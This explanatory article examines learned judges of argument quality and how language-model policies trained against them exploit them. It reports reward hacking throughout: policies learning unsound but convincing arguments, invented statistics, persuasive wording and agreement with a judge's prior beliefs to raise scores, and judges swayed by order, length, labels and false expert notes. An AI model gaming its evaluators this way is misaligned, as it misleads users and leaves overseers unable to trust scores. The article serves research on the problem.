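# Learned judges of argument quality as training targets, and how they are exploited

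## What it means to optimize against a learned judge of arguments

A learned judge is a trained model whose score or verdict is used to measure the quality of an argument or an answer to a question. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) rely heavily on these judges because training a model on its own writing takes far more grading than people can supply, and because nobody can write a rule that picks out the good answers for much of what users ask. So developers collect some human verdicts, train a model to predict them, and use that model to grade the rest. Sometimes they skip the human verdicts and instruct an existing language model to grade.

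Optimizing against a judge means changing the model that writes the arguments, or picking among its outputs, so that the judge's scores go up. Researchers call this model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Optimization is meant to improve the arguments, and up to a point it often does. But the score only approximates quality, and heavy optimization tends to find arguments that score higher than their quality warrants.

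### Sound, persuasive, highly rated

An argument offers some statements, the premises, in support of another, the conclusion. A deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. These definitions, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), suit mathematics well, but few everyday arguments meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains that for everyday arguments, many logicians instead ask for premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to warrant believing it. In the broad sense, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion either follows from them or is well supported by them.

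One argument, adapted from the *Informal Logic* entry, is that you should take an umbrella to work because heavy rain is forecast for this afternoon. If that is the forecast, the argument is sound, but it may still fail to persuade a listener who owns a good raincoat or distrusts forecasters. If the speaker misread the page and the rain was forecast for yesterday, the premise is false and the argument unsound, but a listener who trusts the speaker still takes the umbrella.

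An argument's rating can differ from both its soundness and its persuasiveness. Suppose two people make the same argument for taking an umbrella, citing a forecast of rain, but only one has checked the forecast. A stranger who can't look it up will give both the same mark out of ten, since their words are the same. Adding a made-up rainfall probability to one decimal place would probably raise the mark. A warning that you'll get ill without an umbrella might persuade more people to take one than either version and still get three out of ten.

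A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* points out. Researchers can rarely check soundness directly. They usually have ground truth, an independent check of correctness such as an answer key, which the judge does not see and which covers only the conclusion. Because a sound deduction always ends in a true conclusion, a wrong final answer proves that the deduction was unsound. But unsound deductions can also reach right answers, so the share of correct answers is a ceiling on the share of sound deductions. Comparing a judge with an answer key will therefore, if anything, understate how many bad arguments the judge accepts.

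The worry that persuasion and truth can diverge goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates sets himself apart from the rhetorician, who aims only to persuade. Whether good arguments persuade people is largely an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that good arguments often sway people in laboratory experiments, but that research on political, religious and moral convictions suggests that arguments barely change them.

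Ratings also depend on the audience. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an argument from a debate website that a racial slur in *Huckleberry Finn* should not be censored because the book captured everyday Midwestern speech. How effective readers find this argument may depend strongly on their background. A judge trained on ratings learns from the particular people who supplied them, and only on the dimensions of quality that researchers asked them to rate.

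### Fitting a judge to comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two arguments than to put a number on one, and their choices are more consistent. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, work from pairs for this reason, as do most builders of judges. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each argument a strength $p$, or equivalently a score $r$ with $p = e^{r}$, and sets the probability that a reader prefers argument A to argument B at

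$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 100 readers compare two versions of the umbrella argument, one with made-up rainfall statistics (A) and one without (B), and 75 prefer A. The best-fitting strengths have a ratio of 3 to 1, since 3/(3+1) = 0.75, and the scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If readers also prefer B to a third argument, C, by 75 to 25, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. The model then predicts that readers will prefer A to C nine times in ten, even though nobody has compared those two.

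A learned judge goes a step further and assigns scores to arguments that no reader has seen. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. Developers take a language model, attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, run both texts of each pair through it, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

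which is small when the text that readers chose has much the higher score. For the 75–25 split above, the average loss is 0.69 if the judge gives A and B equal scores, 0.56 if it puts A ahead by 1.10, and 0.63 if it puts A ahead by 2. Training therefore settles near 1.10, which reproduces the readers' preference.

The formula contains only differences between scores and no term for truth. Adding 100 to every score therefore changes no prediction, and no particular score marks the point at which arguments become sound. The judge in the example has accurately learned that readers like invented statistics. Lambert makes a related observation about the data, which is that the chosen answer in a pair only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

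Not every judge is learned from such comparisons. An LLM judge is a large language model that developers instruct or fine-tune to grade another model's output, often against written criteria. A reference-free judge sees the question and the candidate answer but has no correct answer to compare. A persuasion reward scores the policy on whether it changes a listener's mind or wins their approval, without using ratings of quality. The listener may be a person, a simulation or a model of either.

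### Ways of pushing the score up

The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the policy. The policy writes N answers, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In Lambert's example, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user sees the first. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers, so that it writes more text like them, the method is called rejection sampling. Successful runs have used 10 to 30 or more answers per question.

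Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The policy writes, the judge scores, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more probable, round after round. Without some restraint the policy can drift a long way from the language it started with, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective:

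$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the answers the policy writes. If an answer has become ten times as probable, its log ratio is 2.3, which subtracts 0.23 points from the reward when $\beta$ is 0.1.

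The policy that does best under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the judge scores an unsound argument half a point higher than a sound one, and the starting model was equally likely to write either. The unsound argument ends up 1.6 times as probable as the sound one with $\beta$ at 1, and about 150 times as probable with $\beta$ at 0.1. So a weak penalty can turn a small error in the judge into a large change in what the policy writes. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits every other change, including changes towards better arguments.

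Preference optimization gets a similar effect from pairs of texts. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, with no separate reinforcement learning stage. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used DPO with a judge in place of human raters. A policy wrote four answers to each question, the same model judged them without an answer key, and each training pair contained an accepted answer and a rejected one.

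### Reward hacking in numbers

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Wang and colleagues trace it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that a score compresses many properties of a text into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

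Some researchers use a stricter definition, which requires true quality to fall. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem about this case by Skalse and colleagues, which states that an imperfect proxy is safe from hacking only if the proxy or the true reward gives everything the same value. The theorem establishes that exploits exist, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular training run finds them.

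Suppose a policy writes 1,000 arguments, of which 200 are sound. The judge accepts 90% of the sound ones (180) and 60% of the unsound ones (480), so 660 pass, and 27% of those are sound. Developers then train the policy against this judge, and the only effect is to make its unsound arguments more convincing. The judge now accepts 90% of the unsound arguments too (720), so 900 pass, and 20% of those are sound.

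| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments, as a share of all | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate on sound arguments | 90% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate on unsound arguments | 60% | 90% |
| Pass rate | 66% | 90% |
| Sound arguments, as a share of those accepted | 27% | 20% |

The judge's false-positive rate is its acceptance rate on unsound arguments. Its discrimination is its acceptance rate on sound arguments minus that false-positive rate, and here it falls from 30 percentage points to zero. At zero, a verdict carries no information, because accepted arguments are sound exactly as often as arguments in general. The judge-truth gap, which is the pass rate minus the share of arguments that are sound, widens from 46 points to 70. The judge's error rates changed even though the judge did not, because they depend on the arguments it is given, and those are now different.

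After training, the policy passes 90% of the time. At the judge's original error rates, it would pass that often only if every one of its arguments were sound, so someone watching only the pass rate would be pleased.

Zhou, who measured a shift much like this one on grade-school mathematics problems, breaks the gap into its parts. With $s$ for the share of sound arguments, FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the share of sound arguments that the judge rejects,

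$$\text{gap} = (1 - s)\,\text{FPR} - s\,\text{FNR}$$

Before training, the gap is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46. Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed $1 - s$, which is 80 points here. For a policy that is right 95% of the time, the limit is only 5 points. The gap can therefore grow largest where the policy mostly fails, which is also where its developers most want it to improve.

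The same figures show how the selection methods behave before the policy has learned anything. If the policy writes four arguments per question, and the rates are the same for every question, at least one of the four passes the judge 99% of the time. But an argument picked at random from those that pass is sound only 27% of the time. That improves on 20%, but the judge-truth gap is already 72 points. With an accept-or-reject judge, writing more than four arguments per question adds almost nothing to the improvement.

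Pairs for preference optimization look worse. If developers match a random accepted argument with a random rejected one, the accepted argument is sound and the rejected one unsound in 26% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 4%. In 68% of pairs both arguments are unsound, so the policy can learn from them only how accepted unsound arguments differ from rejected ones.

### The disagreement over remedies

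There is little dispute that this can happen, but there is disagreement about what to do. One camp would improve the judge. A more capable model should accept fewer than 60% of unsound arguments to begin with, and developers can also retrain a judge on the outputs that fooled it (adversarial judge training). This works only if the false-positive rate stays low after a policy trains against the new judge. Wang and colleagues are doubtful, arguing that policies and judges that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots.

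Another proposal is to use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several judges into a single reward. If three judges each accept 60% of unsound arguments and their errors are independent, only 22% of unsound arguments get past all three, but if the same arguments fool every judge, 60% still get through. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how many errors its judges share. Zhou argues that reference-free judges share a great many, because all of them respond to how plausible an answer looks.

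Advocates of debate training propose keeping a weak judge but giving the policy an opponent. One model proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and the winner is rewarded according to the judge's verdict. Advocates hope the judge can recognize a flaw when a critic points it out, even if it would never have found the flaw alone. One concern is that the critic's reward also depends on convincing the judge. Zhou treats debate as a separate mechanism that the case against judges working alone does not rule out.

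The remaining option is to rely on outside checks, such as answer keys, tests that run a program, or spot checks, in which people examine a small sample of the judged outputs. Zhou holds that any improvement measured by a reference-free judge is suspect until some signal independent of the candidate answer confirms it. But developers turned to learned judges largely because there is no answer key for arguments about policy, history or ethics, and because human checkers are slow, expensive and open to persuasion themselves.

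## How the judges are built and what they misjudge before any optimization

A learned judge makes mistakes before anyone trains a policy against it, and many of those mistakes come from its labels. Nobody can look up whether an argument about rent control is sound, so builders record something else that they hope correlates with soundness.

| Family | Learns from | Produces | What the label measures |
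|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-quality scorer | Experts' or crowd workers' ratings and comparisons | A score or a ranking | Readers' opinion of the argument |
| Persuasion reward | A listener's belief before and after the argument | The size or probability of a change | Movement of belief, towards truth or away from it |
| LLM judge | A language model's general training, plus written instructions | A grade or a choice, often with reasons | Whatever the instructions ask for, as the model interprets them |

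### Ratings and comparisons of arguments

Researchers who wanted to score arguments automatically long had no shared definition of argument quality. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) organized the existing theories into 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions and eleven narrower ones. Cogency, the logical dimension, is the informal logicians' standard of acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises. Effectiveness, the rhetorical dimension, is success in persuading the target audience, including through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement. Reasonableness, the dialectical dimension, is whether the argument helps settle the issue in a way its audience can accept, including by answering foreseeable counterarguments.

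Even a cogent argument can be unsound. Its premises need only be acceptable, meaning that it is rational to believe them. Wachsmuth and colleagues explain that acceptability is used in place of truth because truth is often unclear. A rater can therefore apply the criterion correctly and still accept a false premise.

Three experts then scored 320 arguments from debate websites on every dimension, from 1 to 3. On the 304 texts that all three considered arguments, scores on different dimensions tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.81 between cogency and effectiveness. Cogent arguments may persuade better, or raters who like an argument may score it higher on everything. Either way, a scorer trained on these labels gets few examples of arguments that persuade without being cogent, the kind a policy under optimization is likely to produce. It also gets almost no examples of good rebuttals.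 Only one of the 304 texts got the top majority score for answering counterarguments, and 231 got the lowest.

Expert ratings on 15 dimensions are slow to collect, so builders of larger sets turned to crowd workers and simpler questions. In 2016, Habernal and Gurevych had five crowd workers mark the more convincing argument in each of 16,000 pairs, and in 2019 Toledo and colleagues collected 14,000 pairs, with 15 to 17 annotators for each (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*). IBM's ranking set, which Gretz and colleagues published in 2020, holds about 30,000 arguments and treats the better argument as the one people prefer, according to the 2024 survey by Wachsmuth and colleagues. None of these labels records whether the premises are true. In a 2017 paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues objected to the word "convincing"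 for Habernal and Gurevych's labels, which they thought reflect rhetorical effectiveness.

The newest method replaces the crowd with language models. Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 open-weight (downloadable) models 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Each model judged every pair three times, choosing the better argument or declaring a tie. A Bradley-Terry model then turned the majority answers into a ranking. The best model, Llama-70B, matched the human label on 53% of pairs. Random answers matched 36%, and always answering "A" matched about 47%.

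The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for Llama-70B. Kappa is supposed to correct for chance, so random answers should score around zero. Here they score 0.29, so the 0.49 is less impressive than it looks. Llama-70B's ranking is more encouraging. Its rank correlation with the human ranking is 0.48, compared with 0.12 for the ranking produced by always answering "A".

The models agreed with each other more often than with people. Qwen2.5-7B, a tenth the size of Llama-70B, matched the larger model's labels on 72% of pairs and the human labels on 50%. Some of that agreement presumably comes from judging the arguments correctly, but some must be shared error, since each model missed the human label about half the time.

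### Changes of mind

A persuasion reward requires a record of how listeners' beliefs changed, and some online forums already provide one. People post an opinion, others challenge it, and the original poster marks any reply that changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses these marks to test language models. The model reads the post and a reply, then predicts whether the poster's view changed, either by playing the poster or by judging from outside. On this test, a model accepts too much if it accepts replies that did not change the real poster's view. A model with a perfect score would still accept every fallacious reply that did change it.

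The other source of labels is a simulated listener. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes ConvinceMe, a benchmark from Google in which a jury of language models reports its belief in a statement before and after reading an argument. If $q$ is a juror's belief before and $p$ the belief after, the score for the argument is

$$c = \operatorname{sgn}(p - q)\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)\Big], \qquad m = \tfrac{p+q}{2}$$

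where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures a policy's drift in reinforcement learning. The sign is positive if belief went up and negative if it went down.

An argument that moves a juror from 50% to 80% confidence scores 0.051, using natural logarithms. An argument that moves a juror from 70% to 100% scores 0.117, although both moves are 30 points. This difference is harmless in a benchmark statistic, but if the score were used as a training reward, the argument that produced certainty would earn more than twice the reward.

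The formula also gives the same credit whether the statement is true or false. ConvinceMe deals with this outside the score, by comparing results on true and false statements and treating persuasiveness on the false ones as something to keep low. This requires ground truth about which statements are false. Developers can build that into the reward if they have it, but not if they turned to persuasion because they lacked it.

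### Language models as graders

LLM judges can give verdicts in several formats. In the single-score format, the judge gives one text a numerical score. For example, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave their models an issue, a stance, an argument and the definition of one quality dimension, and asked for a score from 1 to 3 or "cannot judge". In the pairwise format, the judge picks the better of two texts. A rubric-based judge applies a list of narrower criteria, and a reasoning judge writes an analysis before its verdict. Developers also train judges specifically to reason or apply rubrics, hoping that more careful judging will be harder to exploit.

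Telling the model to consider the sub-dimensions first, such as whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient, made little difference in Ocampo and colleagues' test. Llama-70B matched the human labels on 52.4% of pairs with this prompt and 52.3% with the plain one. The model gave only its final answer, so this is weak evidence about judges that write down their reasoning.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the format. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the experts' definitions, it rated most arguments as medium. With definitions simplified for students, it gave high ratings more often. Google's PaLM 2 returned no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because the argument touched on something its content policy excluded. Both models are now outdated, but developers still have to choose a wording, and that choice sets the standard the policy model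 is later trained towards.

### How far people agree

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The table gives alpha for some of the 15 dimensions. The first column comes from the 2017 study and covers only the two experts who agreed most on each dimension. The other columns come from Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, who recalculated alpha for all three experts and recruited 108 students to rate the same arguments.

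| Dimension | Best pair of experts | All three experts | Students | GPT-3.5, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Sufficiency of the premises | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Appropriateness of style | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
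| Answers to counterarguments | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

These numbers are low, though they are higher than in the 2017 pilot, where seven raters reached at most 0.22 on any dimension. After the pilot, the team discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. The students' figures are somewhat inflated, because where an argument had more than three ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. Experts and students pooled together reach only 0.25, lower than either group alone, so the two groups apparently apply different standards. The experts agreed moderately on whether an argument was good and less on most of the reasons why.

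The last column measures something else. GPT-3.5 gave much the same score each time it saw the same argument, and PaLM 2 was more repeatable still, at 0.98 overall with the same instructions. But a repeatable score can still be wrong. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with people using only arguments on which all three human raters had given the same score. PaLM 2's highest agreement with the raters was 0.71, on appropriateness and on relevance to the debate. GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts about sufficiency, both of the premises and of the answers to counterarguments. The experts agreed unanimously on at most 136 of the 304 arguments for any dimension, so the test leaves out most of the hard cases.

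When readers often disagree about which argument is better, even a perfect scorer will often fail to match their labels. Suppose one argument in each pair really is better, and each reader picks it 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two readers will then agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), and a scorer that always picks the better argument will match a single reader's labels on only 70%. A scorer that matched 80% would have to be predicting the readers' mistakes, yet it would be chosen over the perfect one, because scorers are usually compared by how often they match the labels. Ocampo and colleagues' data have only one crowd worker per pair, so we can't tell how far Llama-70B's 53% is below the best possible result.

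Adding more readers reduces the first problem, noise. The majority of five such readers picks the better argument 84% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. But if most readers like invented statistics, the majority label from a hundred of them will very consistently favor arguments that contain them.

### Sounding persuasive and winning the debate

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgments with a formal test of argument. Thirteen students and nine configurations of language models held 192 text debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team with a database of political arguments. Then 3,234 crowd workers compared short excerpts and chose the speaker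 with the more persuasive arguments, with seven workers judging each comparison.

The workers agreed little on individual comparisons (alpha of 0.188), but left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning workers each ranked the debaters in nearly the same order as the whole group did (alphas between 0.92 and 0.99). Some of this agreement arises because each subgroup's votes also count towards the overall ranking, but the ranking is clearly more than noise.

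The nine model configurations took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. In the formal test, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. A student whom the crowd had ranked 15th came first under these rules, and five students finished in the top ten. The crowd's two favorites, both teams with a database, fell to 13th and 14th. For each of the three models, the team with the database scored higher than the model alone with the crowd, but lower under the formal rules. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings.

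It is less clear what this result shows about logic. The models decided whether they had conceded, so a stubborn debater had an advantage over an honest one, and the rules do not check whether premises are true. Many pairs of debaters never met, and Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests. The result does not show that the students reasoned better than the models, which are also well behind those of late 2026. The findings about the crowd's votes are firmer. The votes were consistent in aggregate, favored the models' prose, and were a poor guide to who would win under a different standard. A scorer fitted to those votes would have the same properties.

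### Scoring the conclusion instead of the argument

Apart from any problems with the labels, an LLM judge makes errors of its own. The best documented is a preference for arguments whose conclusions match the model's prior beliefs. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConvinceQA, a dataset of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. The claims include matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful claims such as hostile stereotypes. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were from 1 to 7.

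The simplest test uses claims with no argument. One judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 and gave the same sentence with "cannot" a 6, with a comment praising its reliance on evidence. Neither sentence contains evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. Across models, the average gap between a harmful claim and its negation ranged from 0.8 to about 2.6 points, and for misinformation it reached 3.4. A bare assertion of the position the judge favored could score 6 or 7, while a well-built argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

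Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, but none removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. That instruction widened the gap in 35–43% of conditions. They also read the explanations that eight models gave for high scores on bare assertions. In 88% of these cases, the explanation mentioned that the argument lacked evidence, but the model gave a high score anyway, often on the grounds that the statement was generally accepted.

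This preference follows what the judge believes, which is only sometimes true. When the belief is true, as it is that drinking bleach does not cure anything, the preference is appropriate. A judge of soundness should prefer true premises and conclusions, and one that marks down misinformation seems useful for training a truthful policy. To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there were no facts to get right. They trained copies of a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on documents that either praised or criticized Anvik. After training on the favorable documents, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and scores for strong arguments against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. After training on the unfavorable ones, scores for insults rose and scores for compliments fell. These are the most extreme cases. The average shifts were between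 1 and 1.7 points, in the predicted direction both times.

The preference appears to come from ordinary training. The researchers could test each training stage for one family of models, Tulu 3. The misinformation gap was 2.4 points after training on example answers, 3.3 after direct preference optimization and 3.1 after final reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The researchers blame the training data more than the optimization method. Greater capability does not obviously reduce the preference. DeepSeek V3.2, the strongest of the models with published gaps for harmful claims, had the second-widest gap.

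The judges' scores for essays and debates also depended on the conclusion being argued. Gemma-2-9b scored a well-written essay for a harmful conclusion 3.4 points lower than an essay of identical structure for the opposite conclusion. The gap was 2.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. In debates with matching speeches, the side with the true conclusion scored up to 2.2 points higher. Asking for explicit reasoning strengthened the preference in 40% of conditions. In the worst case, OLMo's gap between debaters grew from 0.4 points to 2.9.

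A policy in training can easily score well with such a judge by agreeing with it. This will look like accuracy when the judge's beliefs are right, but when they are wrong, a policy that argues soundly for the correct answer scores lower than one that repeats the judge's mistake.

### The better advocate and the first speaker

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests what persuades a judge on questions that divide experts, where prior belief is less of a guide. It uses 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty judge set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and decided the case.

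The cases have no right answer to compare with, so Suttle and Lillis measured how often each advocate won. Each advocate argued both sides of every case, so each would win half the time if the judges decided purely on the law and facts, regardless of the advocates' skill. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The table shows six of the judges. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the judge first decided a case without any arguments and then, starting afresh, saw an argument for the opposite side only.

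| Judge | Wins of the strongest advocate over the weakest | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
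| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so the last two figures in its row are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

A judge that a policy cannot sway may be a good judge, or it may be ignoring the arguments, so the first column is misleading on its own. GPT-5 nano was the judge least affected by the advocates' skill, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the two sides merely swapped places, and it gave way to a one-sided argument 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. Gemini also responded little to the advocates' skill, but it kept its decisions in the other two tests.

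A judge is sometimes right to side with the better advocate, because it should respond to a good point that the other side has missed. To test whether substance mattered, Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue against itself, giving one copy the arguments that lawyers had made in the case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. So legal content persuades these judges to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rest is style.

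Order should not affect a verdict, although some of the apparent effect may be chance. With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in 97% of runs, so two runs would disagree at most about 6% of the time. Changing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, well above that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer in 92% of runs, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time, and chance alone could explain the 11% of its verdicts that changed with the order. Eight of the 20 judges consistently preferred one position, three favoring the first party and five the second, so a developer cannot correct for this bias without testing the particular judge.

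Judgments depend on framing as well as order. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the opposing argument as a user's reply to its own earlier decision, it changed its mind in 55% of cases instead of 11%. The GPT models mostly did the opposite and kept their earlier decisions. Like Claude, the eight models tested in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) on multiple-choice questions with known answers were more likely to accept a rival answer when it came as a follow-up from a user than when they compared the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning in the user's message made them more likely to accept the rival answer, even when the reasoning led to a wrong one. A judge that performs well on pairs may therefore perform worse in a conversation, including one in which the policy can reply to the judge.

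### Length, labels and other irrelevant cues

Some errors have little to do with the argument. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalog of judges' biases that is typical of the early work, lists preferences for longer answers, cited authorities, majority opinions and displayed reasoning steps, along with a tendency to overlook fallacies. It also cites earlier studies of a judge's preference for its own writing. The preference for length may begin with people. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth (2020) found that a corpus of human ratings had a length bias strong enough to cast doubt on scorers trained on it. Toledo and colleagues had already controlled for length when they built their pairs. A longer argument may well contain more support, so this bias is hard to remove without also penalizing thoroughness.

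Judges have no such justification for being swayed by labels attached to an answer. *The Silent Judge* kept pairs of answers fixed and changed only their supposed source and date. Two judges favored answers labeled as new over those labeled as old. They also favored answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other people, and ranked those attributed to language models last. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels and referred to the content instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that closed models such as Claude and Gemini were at least as biased by such cues as open-weight ones, and less likely to mention them. A judge's explanations are therefore weak evidence of what drives its scores. *Can You Trick the Grader?* found that persuasive wording also raised judges' scores for incorrect mathematics solutions, by up to 8% on average, and that larger models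 were not much more resistant.

These cues can still sway judges that are able to check the facts for themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can run commands and inspect the results of another model's work. In one case the task was to move a database, and two judges both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also seen a false note from a supposed expert pre-screening gave the work 0.70 and failed it, while the judge without the note gave it 0.99.

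## The view that any fixed judge comes to reward convincing errors

A judge with the biases just described can be right most of the time, but on the view in this section, it won't stay right once a policy trains against it. A judge with no answer key can respond only to how an answer looks. Looking right and being right usually go together, so the judge does well in tests. But some wrong answers look right too, and they earn the policy the same reward as correct ones. On questions the policy can't solve, they are the only answers that earn any reward. Training therefore makes these errors more common, and as long as the judge stays fixed, it keeps rewarding them.

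### A true score that rises and then falls

The classic evidence comes from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Plotting a judge's score against true quality takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

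The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, so it measures how far optimization has gone. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the gold score rises per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as $d$ grows. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, which is 0.6 for 4 answers, 1.8 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so even a huge number of samples moves the policy only a modest distance.

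With best-of-N, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, to use invented values, the score would peak at about 150 answers per question and lose its whole gain at about 24 million. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its gain at 2.7 times that distance. A careless developer is much more likely to overshoot with reinforcement learning, because each update starts where the last one ended and so $d$ grows far more easily. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

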